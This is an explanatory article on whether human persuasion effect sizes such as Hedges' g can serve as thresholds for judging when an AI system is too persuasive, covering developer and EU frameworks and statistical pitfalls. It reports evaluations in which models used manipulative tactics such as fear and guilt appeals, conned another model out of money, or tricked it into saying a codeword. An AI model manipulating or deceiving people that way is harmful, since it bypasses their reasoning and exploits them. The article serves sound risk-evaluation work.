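# Human persuasion effect sizes as a baseline for judging when an AI system is too persuasive

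## What does it mean to judge an AI's persuasiveness by human effect sizes?

Psychologists and communication researchers define persuasion as changing what someone believes, intends or does by communicating with them. They have run experiments on it for decades and report the results as effect sizes, which measure how far a message moved the people who received it. In the 2020s, researchers began running the same kind of experiment with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of these models now move opinions further than trained human persuaders can. AI companies and the governments that oversee them therefore want a way to tell when a model is persuasive enough that fraudsters or propagandists could do serious harm with it.

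An obvious way to judge whether an AI is too persuasive is to compare it with people. Experiments on human persuasion provide a figure for how persuasive people typically are. An evaluator could measure the AI in the same way and call it too persuasive if its figure were far enough above the human one. Whether this works depends on what the figures are, and a single experiment is enough to show how researchers produce them.

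### One persuasion experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked online participants how far they agreed with one of ten UK policy stances, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI told to argue for the stance, a human told to do the same, or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the stance again, and the researchers compared the groups.

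The people who had the neutral chat are the control group. The result would mean little without them, because anyone who answers the same question twice may answer a bit differently the second time, having thought about it in between, guessed what the study is about, or forgotten their first answer. Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 59 after the persuasive chats and from 45 to 47 after the neutral ones. The effect of persuasion is the 12-point difference between 59 and 47, since the other two points would have happened anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in respects that nobody measured, so a difference that appears afterwards must come from the conversations or from luck. Large samples make luck an unlikely explanation.

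A percentage-point effect is the difference between groups in the original units. In the first two of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved agreement by about 13.9 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 points for competitive debaters and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament.

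Experiments differ a good deal in their comparator, the group with which the persuaded group is compared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, also took ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. Its control group, though, read information cards that were themselves slanted. An effect in that study is therefore what the AI achieved beyond the effect of the cards, which is a harder test than beating a chat about nothing in particular.

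### From points to effect sizes

Points are easy to understand, but they aren't enough on their own because studies use different scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gathered seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Some recorded answers on five-point scales, some on 101-point scales, and some as the proportion of people who complied. Half a point out of five and 12 points out of 100 cannot be averaged until they are converted to a common scale.

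The usual remedy starts from the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the answers form a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for example, participants' support for a policy before any conversation averaged 47.15 on a 0–100 scale, with a standard deviation of 27.41. Opinions varied widely, so answers of 25 or 70 were not unusual.

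A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by a standard deviation. A value of 0.5 means that the persuaded group scored half a standard deviation above the control group. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that two studies get the same value if their differences are the same fraction of their standard deviations, whatever scales they used. Hedges' g, the version most relevant here, uses a standard deviation pooled from both groups and corrects for small samples.

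Once every study has such a number, researchers can combine the numbers in a meta-analysis. Cochrane, a health-research organisation whose handbook is a standard guide to the method, describes computing the same summary number for each study and then taking a weighted average, normally with more weight on studies that estimate their effect more precisely. The result is a single figure such as "g = 0.3", and people mean this kind of figure when they talk about a typical human effect.

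### Persuasion, manipulation and misuse

This arithmetic doesn't distinguish good persuasion from bad. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Either kind can move a person's answer on a slider from 45 to 59. The DeepMind team therefore call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" and avoid calling it "manipulative".

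In the public-policy experiments, the researchers gave the model the same covert goal with and without an instruction to use manipulative tactics. With the instruction, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one such tactic, most often an appeal to fear or guilt or an attack on some other group. Without it, the share was 8.8%. They detected no difference between the two versions in how many people changed their views, so an evaluator who looked only at the effect sizes would have missed the difference in tactics.

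Misuse is a separate matter, because it depends on who is using the model and for what purpose. When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, first described its persuasion tests, one reason it gave was that persuasion "may ultimately be tied to certain kinds of misuse", such as disinformation and persuading people to act against their own interests. The link is real but loose, because an AI can have a large persuasive effect that few people would call misuse. In the last of the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation achieves and raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

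A misuse threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator judges that bad actors could do serious harm with a model, and so requires extra safeguards. Many safety policies also have a lower alert threshold, which triggers a closer look. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a requirement from those commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A numerical threshold for persuasiveness could meet that requirement, but a vague worry about persuasive machines does not.

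### The proposal and the case for it

The proposal to take that number from human research comes down to a short argument:

1. The literature on human persuasion gives a typical effect, expressed as a value of g.
2. An evaluation of an AI model gives the model's own value of g.
3. If the model's value exceeds the human value by a margin that the evaluator has set beforehand, the model has crossed the threshold.

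The argument has the same form whether the threshold is for misuse or for an alert, though an alert requires much weaker evidence. The margin does not have to be positive. Raman and colleagues advise developers to leave room for error and to consider a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for models that anyone will be able to download.

Human persuaders are the right baseline for an AI, at least if the worry is about what the AI adds. Propagandists and fraudsters already have human persuaders, and society has some experience of what those persuaders can do. For dangerous capabilities in general, Raman and colleagues recommend estimating how likely the harm is without AI, then how much the model increases it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same logic in an experiment on immigration policy. Some participants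 talked to a chatbot, others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing the case, and the rest watched something unrelated to politics.

A human baseline also stays where it is. If a developer compares each new model only with the models already on sale, every release can look like a small step while the total climbs, and Raman and colleagues warn against exactly that. The human average doesn't go up because a competitor shipped something last month. (They add that a risk people already live with is no excuse for accepting the same risk from a machine. So a model that merely matches people has not thereby been shown to be safe.)

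Evaluators use different questions and answer formats, and g is meant to put their results on a common scale with one another and with human studies from long before chatbots. It also has an advantage over statistical significance, because with enough participants almost any difference becomes significant. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 participants, enough to detect that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual added less than half a point to its effect. An effect size measures how large a difference is, whereas a threshold based on significance alone would be useless because a difference this small could cross it.

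The human literature is also very large. In 2018, Rains, Levine and Weber combined 149 meta-analyses of human communication, covering more than 60 years of research and more than 8 million participants, and found an average correlation of .21. No developer is likely to run a human comparison on that scale.

Most developers would struggle to run a contest between human and AI persuaders at even a tenth the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' study. That team recruited 295 human persuaders. They paid 56 debaters £30 an hour for about eight hours of research each, or about £13,000 before the debates that counted, and paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. They found persuasive laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Persuaders and participants had to be online at the same time, so the experiment ran in four-hour windows each day. The studies took seven months, and the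 AI side included two versions of Claude Opus. A company testing a new model before release may have only weeks. That is enough time to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, and the company can compare the results with a published human effect size for free.

The last consideration is the strongest. A figure from the literature exists before the test, so the evaluator can set the threshold before anyone knows whether the model will exceed it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead bases its recommended "yellow line" for persuasion, a 60% success rate, on the results of its own experiments, and then reports that Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it with human participants. The line may be sensible, but someone who sets it after seeing the results could have chosen 50% or 80%, and readers can't be sure why they chose 60%. A commercial developer with a launch date has a strong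 incentive to choose a threshold that its model stays under.

OpenAI came close to the better practice in 2024. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document for one of its models, the company graded persuasiveness against thresholds it had registered in advance. It expressed the voice mode's results as a share of the human effect: 78% for audio clips and 65% for conversations. OpenAI got the human figures by testing people alongside the model, whereas the proposal would avoid that work by taking them from the literature.

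### Is 12 points above or below the line?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new chatbot is more persuasive than a typical human. In a test, the chatbot moves agreement by 12 points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group. This is a realistic result, since one version of GPT-4o moved agreement by 11.76 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. As its human reference, the developer uses g = 0.43, which is the average correlation of .21 converted to a standardised difference.

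The two numbers can't be compared directly, because 12 is in points and 0.43 is in standard deviations. If the chatbot's participants varied as much as those in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, where the standard deviation was 27.41, the chatbot's effect would be 12 divided by 27.41, or 0.44, slightly above the human figure. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30, the effect would be 0.40, slightly below it. The chatbot would be no less persuasive in any ordinary sense, since it would have moved people just as far. If the developer had allowed a margin of even 0.05 above the human figure, the chatbot would pass in both cases.

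So the verdict is delicate even when the arithmetic is simple, and it rests on three assumptions that the arithmetic cannot check.

Judging an AI's persuasiveness by human effect sizes assumes that both numbers lie on a single scale. Higgins and colleagues point out that standardising attributes differences in standard deviation between studies to the measuring scales, not to the people. In the example, the scale was 0 to 100 both times, so any difference in standard deviation came from the people. Effect sizes also depend on the comparator, so 0.44 relative to a neutral chat is not equivalent to 0.44 relative to slanted information cards.

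The argument also assumes that 0.43 is a fair estimate of what human persuaders achieve when they attempt the sort of thing the chatbot attempted. The size of the literature does not guarantee this, because an average over 8 million participants can be very precise and still measure something else.

Finally, a developer can learn about misuse from an AI crossing the line only if a larger effect means more harm. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI was more persuasive than every class of human they tested, are cautious about this. They note that online messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive each exposure is, and that 14 minutes of someone's attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. A propagandist with a mediocre message and ten million readers may well do more damage than one whose chatbot moves a few thousand people by 12 points each.

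## How do AI developers and regulators now decide that a model is too persuasive?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have each set a threshold for persuasion or manipulation, and the European Union has set one in law. They compare the AI with quite different things, none of which is the average human effect from the research literature. OpenAI came closest to using a human baseline, but it has since dropped its threshold.

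### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four catastrophic risks that the company would track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The reasoning was about cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model can produce anything within its ability for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore asked what quality of human persuasion a model could mass-produce, and defined four levels:

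- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** as persuasive as typical human-written content, for example an op-ed from a reputable news source, or as a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. It could therefore release a model as persuasive as an ordinary person, even though it expected such a model to help scammers and biased journalists much as "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would.

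Researchers can test the lower half of this scale by showing some people an op-ed and others a model's text and comparing the results. For the high level, OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent is or how to measure one. People who change opinion across a country usually do it over years, with followers or an office behind them, and no experimenter can randomly assign participants to 14 minutes with such a person. The critical level includes no human comparison. The human baseline therefore worked only up to medium, the point where OpenAI needed it to decide on a release. The AI tested by Hackenburg and colleagues beat champion debaters, so it is clearly above a typical person, but nobody could tell from these definitions whether it reaches the high level. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

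### How OpenAI measured its models

GPT-4o's results in 2024 suggest roughly where OpenAI set the boundary between low and medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance but did not publish them. In the text tests, participants read AI-written articles or talked to a chatbot about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated text as marginally medium and the voice mode, which was less persuasive than humans, as low. A model's overall rating was its worst rating in any category, and GPT-4o was low in the other three, so persuasion alone made it a medium-risk model.

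When the researchers surveyed the voice participants again a week later, the effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI audio clips, both close to zero. The four levels did not account for how long an effect lasts, although a campaign can change an election result only if its effect lasts until people vote.

The main test had changed by the time of OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. The new test used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. One example is the view that guests should take off their shoes by default. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators made 3,000 evaluations, grading the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

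OpenAI reported the result as a percentile, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80–90%. The company reserved "superhuman" for results far above the 95th percentile and rated o3-mini as medium.

This probability is an effect size in disguise. If the grades of AI and human replies follow bell curves with the same spread, the probability *P* and the standardised difference *d* (which is Hedges' g without the small-sample correction) are related by

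*P* = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A probability of 80% corresponds to a *d* of about 1.2, 90% to 1.8, and 95% to 2.3. These values look enormous beside the 0.43 that stood for a typical human effect in the earlier example. But 0.43 describes how far messages moved the people who received them. The values from the Reddit test describe how much better the AI's replies were than human replies in the opinion of a grader. None of the graders had to change their mind about shoes. An evaluator who compared 1.2 with 0.43 would conclude that o3-mini was almost three times as persuasive as people, and the conclusion would be worthless.

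It is also hard to see how the top few per cent of Reddit replies relate to a country-wide change agent. OpenAI explained the medium score by writing that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers and did not reach the high threshold. In practice, "high" seems to have come to mean something like beating the best human writers, which is at least measurable but is a much lower standard than influencing a whole country.

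Two further tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. Without its safety measures, o3-mini got a payment in 79% of the conversations but only 9% of the money available. Either figure could reasonably serve as its success rate, but they give very different impressions of how dangerous the model is. In MakeMeSay, a model has to trick GPT-4o into using a secret codeword without becoming suspicious, and o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI labelled both tests "contextual". The tests cost little to run and can be repeated thousands of times, but they measure how easily GPT-4o gives in, and people may be harder or easier to fool.

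### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which took effect in April 2025, removed persuasion from the tracked risks. Under this version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

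OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet its criteria for a tracked risk. It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one. Persuasion is arguably a net new risk, since OpenAI itself argued in 2023 that AI makes it almost free. The last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is probably harder to meet, because propaganda usually takes time to work and other people can answer it in the meantime.

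OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures depend on what users do with a model. Under the 2025 framework, no degree of persuasiveness is enough by itself to delay a release or require new safeguards. Part of the old category remains in OpenAI's definition of "long-range autonomy", a capability it wants to research, which includes successful social engineering when an attack requires it.

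Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework as a whole divided AI safety and security experts. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a "Research Category". The objection is fair, because OpenAI created those categories for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear weapons there partly because it cannot study them fully outside a classified setting, and persuasion is much easier to study. A threshold can also stop a release, whereas a misuse investigation starts only once someone is misusing the model.

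### Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite by adding harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework. A model reaches this misuse threshold if, while interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations the company has identified, and if one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same definition, which the company still calls exploratory.

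"Additional" here means compared with a world without generative AI. That baseline includes human persuaders, but a model doesn't have to be better than them to reach the threshold. A model no more persuasive than an average person could in principle reach it if its ability to hold a million conversations at once added enough harm. A highly persuasive model would not reach it if it were confined to trivial subjects.

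DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below the misuse threshold, to warn it that a model may reach the misuse threshold before the next full assessment. The alert may draw on test results, expert judgement and other information. DeepMind gives no value for it in the framework or in the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model reaches the alert threshold but DeepMind judges that the risks are acceptable and the misuse threshold is still distant, it may respond by updating the alert. That is sensible, because an early warning that comes too soon is not much use, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model was close to the alert threshold or whether the threshold has moved. The Seoul commitments call for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, and at present only DeepMind can assess this one.

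### The Gemini 3 Pro test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test behind the first published verdict. The test follows the approach of the company's larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as the foundation for testing its models. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a given position and allowed, but not required, to use a set of manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.

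Participants rated their opinions numerically before and after. DeepMind measured behaviour by recording whether participants were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. It then compared the two groups using an odds ratio.

Estimating how many people a model would persuade requires the percentages who change their belief as well as the odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If half the flashcard readers change their belief, their odds are 1. An odds ratio of 3.6 then puts the chatbot group's odds at 3.6, which means that about 78% of them change, an extra 28 people in every hundred. If only 5% of the flashcard readers change, the same odds ratio implies about 16% in the chatbot group, an extra 11 people in every hundred.

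Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures. DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models and reported that the results did not come near the alert thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both when told to persuade and when only asked to help someone decide, but DeepMind saw no sign that this made it more effective. The company relies mainly on effectiveness when deciding whether a model has reached the misuse threshold, because that threshold concerns what a model can achieve.

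Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and still below the alert threshold. Using the highest of several results is cautious for a safety test, but it tends to overstate the model's typical effect because which result is highest depends partly on chance. The estimate is also imprecise. Even if all 610 participants were included in the calculation and half of the flashcard readers changed their belief, an odds ratio of 3.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.2. If the unpublished alert threshold were 5, a result of 3.6 would be below it but would not rule out a true value above it.

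The test also had no human persuader. Gemini may have beaten the flashcards because it argued better, or because a conversation holds people's attention and lets them raise their own doubts. A person in the same chat might have done just as well. This is less of a flaw for DeepMind's purposes than it would be for OpenAI's old scale, because DeepMind wants to know what AI adds to a world without it. But flashcards are a weak substitute for that world, because fraudsters can already telephone their victims.

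DeepMind partly agrees with the likely reason for OpenAI's decision to remove the category altogether. It observes that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than some other harms and that society can defend itself, and it uses this to argue against very costly measures to keep the model from being stolen. The same observation can support either policy, and I expect it to hold less well as models take on longer and more personal conversations.

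### A success rate in Shanghai and a harm test in Brussels

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets its "yellow line", or early warning, at a 60% success rate. This figure is easy to check and explain, unlike a comparison to a country-wide change agent.

The weakness of a fixed threshold for the success rate is that some people change their answers without any persuasion. Suppose 60% of participants move towards the AI's position on some topic, but 35% would have done so after a neutral chat. The AI is then responsible for 25 percentage points. If only 10% would have moved anyway, it is responsible for 50. Unless evaluators subtract the rate in a control group, a fixed threshold is stricter on topics where opinions drift more. A success rate also depends on how far someone must move to count as persuaded, since a tiny shift on a slider is much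 easier to achieve than a change of sides.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

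The law compares what the person decided with what they would have decided without the technique, which is the comparison a control group makes possible in an experiment. But the ban doesn't depend on the size of the average effect. It could cover a chatbot that rarely persuades anybody but tricks a few people out of their savings, and it doesn't cover one that changes thousands of minds with accurate reasons.

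The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, is closer to the companies' own frameworks. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, and are expected to define measurable levels of risk themselves. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation even though it removed that risk from its own framework.

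| Approach | What the AI is compared with | Where the line lies | Is there a public number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, four levels (2023–2025) | Human persuasion, from a poor article to a "country-wide change agent" | No release above "medium" | No |
| OpenAI, Reddit test | Human replies to the same posts | "Superhuman" far above the 95th percentile | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | A world without generative AI; flashcards in the test | Severe additional harm, with an earlier alert | No |
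| Shanghai AI Laboratory, yellow line | The laboratory's own experimental results | 60% success rate | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The decision the person would otherwise have made | Actual or reasonably likely significant harm | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | No |

None of these lines is expressed as a value of g, but DeepMind's result can be converted to test it against the proposed human baseline. A standard formula multiplies the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π to give an approximate standardised difference, assuming that a yes-or-no outcome reflects an underlying attitude with a roughly bell-shaped spread. DeepMind's odds ratio of 3.6 converts to about 0.71. That is well above 0.43, so an evaluator who allowed a margin of 0.2 over the average human effect would declare Gemini 3 Pro too persuasive. DeepMind, however, reported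 from the same data that the model was far below its alert threshold.

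## How is Hedges' g calculated, and what does it hide?

Converting Gemini 3 Pro's odds ratio and the human correlation expresses both in standard deviations, but the results are comparable only if the underlying standard deviations are comparable too. This problem is easiest to see in a single experiment, where researchers can calculate g directly from people's answers.

### The calculation

Suppose 10 people talk to a persuasive chatbot and 10 others have a neutral chat. Afterwards, the persuaded group's agreement averages 59 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 32. The control group averages 47, with a standard deviation of 28. The first step is to combine the two standard deviations into one:

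*s*pooled = √{ [(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2) }

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the groups' standard deviations. The formula averages the squares of the standard deviations, with more weight on the larger group, then takes the square root. In this example the result is about 30.

The second step divides the difference between the group averages, *M*₁ and *M*₂, by the pooled standard deviation. The result is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

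*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*pooled = 12/30 = 0.40

In small samples, d is too large on average, because a small sample tends to underestimate how much people vary and d has that estimate in its denominator. Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, worked out the size of this bias and how to remove it. The correction multiplies d by a factor J, which depends only on the degrees of freedom, *df*, equal to the total number of participants minus two:

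*J* = 1 − 3/(4*df* − 1)

*g* = *J* × *d*

With 10 people per group, *df* is 18 and J is 0.958, so a d of 0.40 becomes a g of 0.38. With 1,600 participants in total, J is 0.9995 and g is 0.40 again. (The formula for J is an approximation, but a very good one. For 18 degrees of freedom, the exact value in Hedges's table is 0.95765, and the formula gives 0.95775.)

The correction matters in a meta-analysis of many small studies. Hedges considered experiments with five people per group in which the analyst estimates the standard deviation from the control group alone. These experiments overestimate the effect by about 25%, and averaging more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

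AI persuasion experiments usually have hundreds or thousands of participants, so J hardly changes g, but chance still affects the estimate. With 800 people in each group, a g of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.50. The developer in the running example could therefore test 1,600 people and still not know whether its chatbot's true effect is above or below 0.43.

### Which standard deviation?

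The standard deviation in the denominator is called the standardiser, and researchers can choose from several. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 30, the chatbot's 12 points would be 0.60, well above the human reference, instead of 0.40.

Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse which of two groups shows the larger effect. *Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009) describes an experiment on how much more slowly people react to a sound they have just had to ignore. The delay was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones. But older adults' reaction times also varied more, so d was 0.58 for them and 0.83 for the younger group. The researchers who ran the experiment argued that standardising had created an apparent age difference in earlier studies.

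Persuasion experiments offer a further choice, because many of them ask the same question before and after the conversation. Researchers can then calculate how far each person moved and use the standard deviation of those changes. It is usually much smaller than the standard deviation of the answers, since most people who start at 80 finish somewhere near 80. If the answers have the same standard deviation *s* before and after, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, then

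*s*change = *s*√[2(1 − *r*)]

With *s* = 30 and a correlation of .8, the standard deviation of the changes is 19.0, so a 12-point change gives an effect size of 0.63. With a correlation of .9, the standard deviation falls to 13.4 and the effect size rises to 0.89. The developer could report 0.40 or 0.89 from the same experiment without an arithmetic error.

Hopkins and Rowlands (2024), in *Standardization and other approaches to meta-analyze differences in means*, calculated how much dividing by the standard deviation of the changes can inflate an effect. In their example, a treatment shifts everyone equally, by one standard deviation of the true differences between people. The effect of 1.00 became 2.12 when repeated measurements had a correlation of .90, and 7.04 when the correlation was .99. They argue for dividing by the standard deviation between people before the treatment, because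 the standard deviation of the changes has no useful meaning outside the study. Most meta-analysts of such trials have used something else, which Hopkins and Rowlands blame on misleading advice in journals and in meta-analysis software.

Their argument also counts against Hedges' g in its usual form, which pools the two groups' standard deviations after the treatment. Suppose the chatbot moves half of its participants by 24 points and the rest not at all. The average shift is still 12 points, but the treated group's answers are now more spread out than the control group's. If the control group's standard deviation is 30, the pooled one is about 31, and the effect falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Glass's delta avoids this by using only the control group's standard deviation. Cochrane uses g, assuming that the two groups vary about equally. The difference in this example is small, and trivial compared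 with the error from using changes.

Readers can't always tell which standardiser was used for a published effect size, especially if someone else calculated it later. Hölbling and colleagues found no standardised effects reported in the seven studies in their meta-analysis, so they calculated them from means and standard deviations or from test statistics such as *t*. In a simple comparison of two groups, *d* = *t*√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). The formula can also be applied to a *t* from a test on changes, but then it gives 0.63 where the answers themselves would give 0.40.

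### Noise, narrow samples and adjustment

Even if every study uses the standard deviation of people's answers, that number depends on how well the researchers measured opinion and whom they recruited.

Part of the spread in any set of answers is noise, because people misread a question or click 65 when on another day they would have clicked 55. Reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people. Random noise barely changes the average difference between large groups, but it increases the standard deviation, so it shrinks g. Hedges showed that an effect measured with reliability ρ is √ρ times the error-free effect. With a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 0.50 is measured as 0.42, which moves it from above the human reference to just below it.

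Asking more questions and averaging the answers reduces noise, which increases g. Simpson (2017), in *The misdirection of public policy*, calculates that a fairly well-designed test with twenty questions can produce more than double the effect size of a single question. If the human studies used long questionnaires and the AI study used one slider, the AI would look less persuasive than it is.

The choice of participants can change the effect size just as much. Simpson imagines two farmers who test the same fertiliser on bean plants. One picks plants at random, and the other picks only plants whose young beans are all about the same length. The fertiliser adds the same length to the beans in both trials, but the second farmer reports a much larger effect size because the beans in that trial differ less in length to begin with. Simpson also simulated an educational experiment in which every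 pupil in a school year gained the same amount. The year was split into four classes by ability. The effect size was 0.5 across the whole year, about 0.65 within the top or bottom class, and about 0.7 within either middle class.

If everyone in the chatbot's sample starts near the middle of the scale, the standard deviation might be 15, and a 12-point effect gives a g of 0.80. The same effect gives a g of only 0.30 in a polarised sample, where half the people start near 10, half start near 90, and the standard deviation is about 40. Researchers can correct for both unreliability and selection, but they need figures that studies seldom report, such as how much the wider population varies.

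Problems caused by statistical adjustment are harder to notice because adjustment is good practice. Analysts often use people's initial answers to predict their final ones, then estimate the effect of the conversation from the remaining variation. If the correlation between the two answers is .8, the unexplained standard deviation falls from 30 to 30 × √(1 − .8²), or 18. The 12-point estimate is then about as precise as an unadjusted estimate from almost three times as many participants.

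Opinions still have a standard deviation of 30 points, however well the analyst can predict them. Dividing the 12-point difference by 30 gives 0.40. Dividing it by 18, the standard deviation left after adjusting for earlier opinions, gives 0.67, and the extra 0.27 comes only from knowing what people thought beforehand. The analyst should divide the adjusted difference by the unadjusted standard deviation. Baguley describes a similar problem with characteristics such as sex: if men and women differ on the outcome, adding sex to the analysis reduces the unexplained variation and raises d.

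| What the 12 points are divided by | Standard deviation | Effect size | Compared with 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a polarised sample | 40 | 0.30 | Below |
| Answers in a varied sample | 30 | 0.40 | Below |
| Answers in a less varied sample | 20 | 0.60 | Above |
| Changes, correlation .8 | 19.0 | 0.63 | Above |
| Unexplained variation, correlation .8 | 18 | 0.67 | Above |
| Answers in a narrow sample | 15 | 0.80 | Above |
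| Changes, correlation .9 | 13.4 | 0.89 | Above |

### Converting correlations and odds ratios

The human reference of 0.43 comes from a correlation of .21, by the formula

*d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²)

A correlation of .10 becomes a *d* of 0.20. The formula assumes that *r* relates an outcome to membership in one of two equally large groups, such as people who did and didn't receive a message. If 90% of the participants had received the message, the 2 in the formula would become 3.33, and a correlation of .21 would correspond to a *d* of 0.72. If *r* instead relates agreement to something continuous, such as the amount of evidence in a message, the formula still produces a *d*, even though the study didn't compare two groups.

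The conversion for odds ratios, which gave 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro, is

*d* = ln(OR) × 0.551

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.551 is √3/π. An odds ratio of 2 becomes 0.38. To reach the human reference of 0.43, an AI would need an odds ratio of about 2.2. Besides a roughly bell-shaped measurement behind the yes-or-no outcome, the formula assumes, as Cochrane points out, that this measurement varies equally in both groups.

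The meaning of d depends on what the underlying measurement is as much as on its shape. If the yes-or-no question is whether someone supports a policy, the underlying measurement is their level of support, and d is in standard deviations of opinion. Google DeepMind's odds ratio of 3.6 was for belief change. If that outcome is whether someone moved far enough to count as changed, the underlying measurement is how far they moved, and the resulting d of 0.71 is in standard deviations of changes, the same standardiser that turned 12 points into 0.63 or 0.89.

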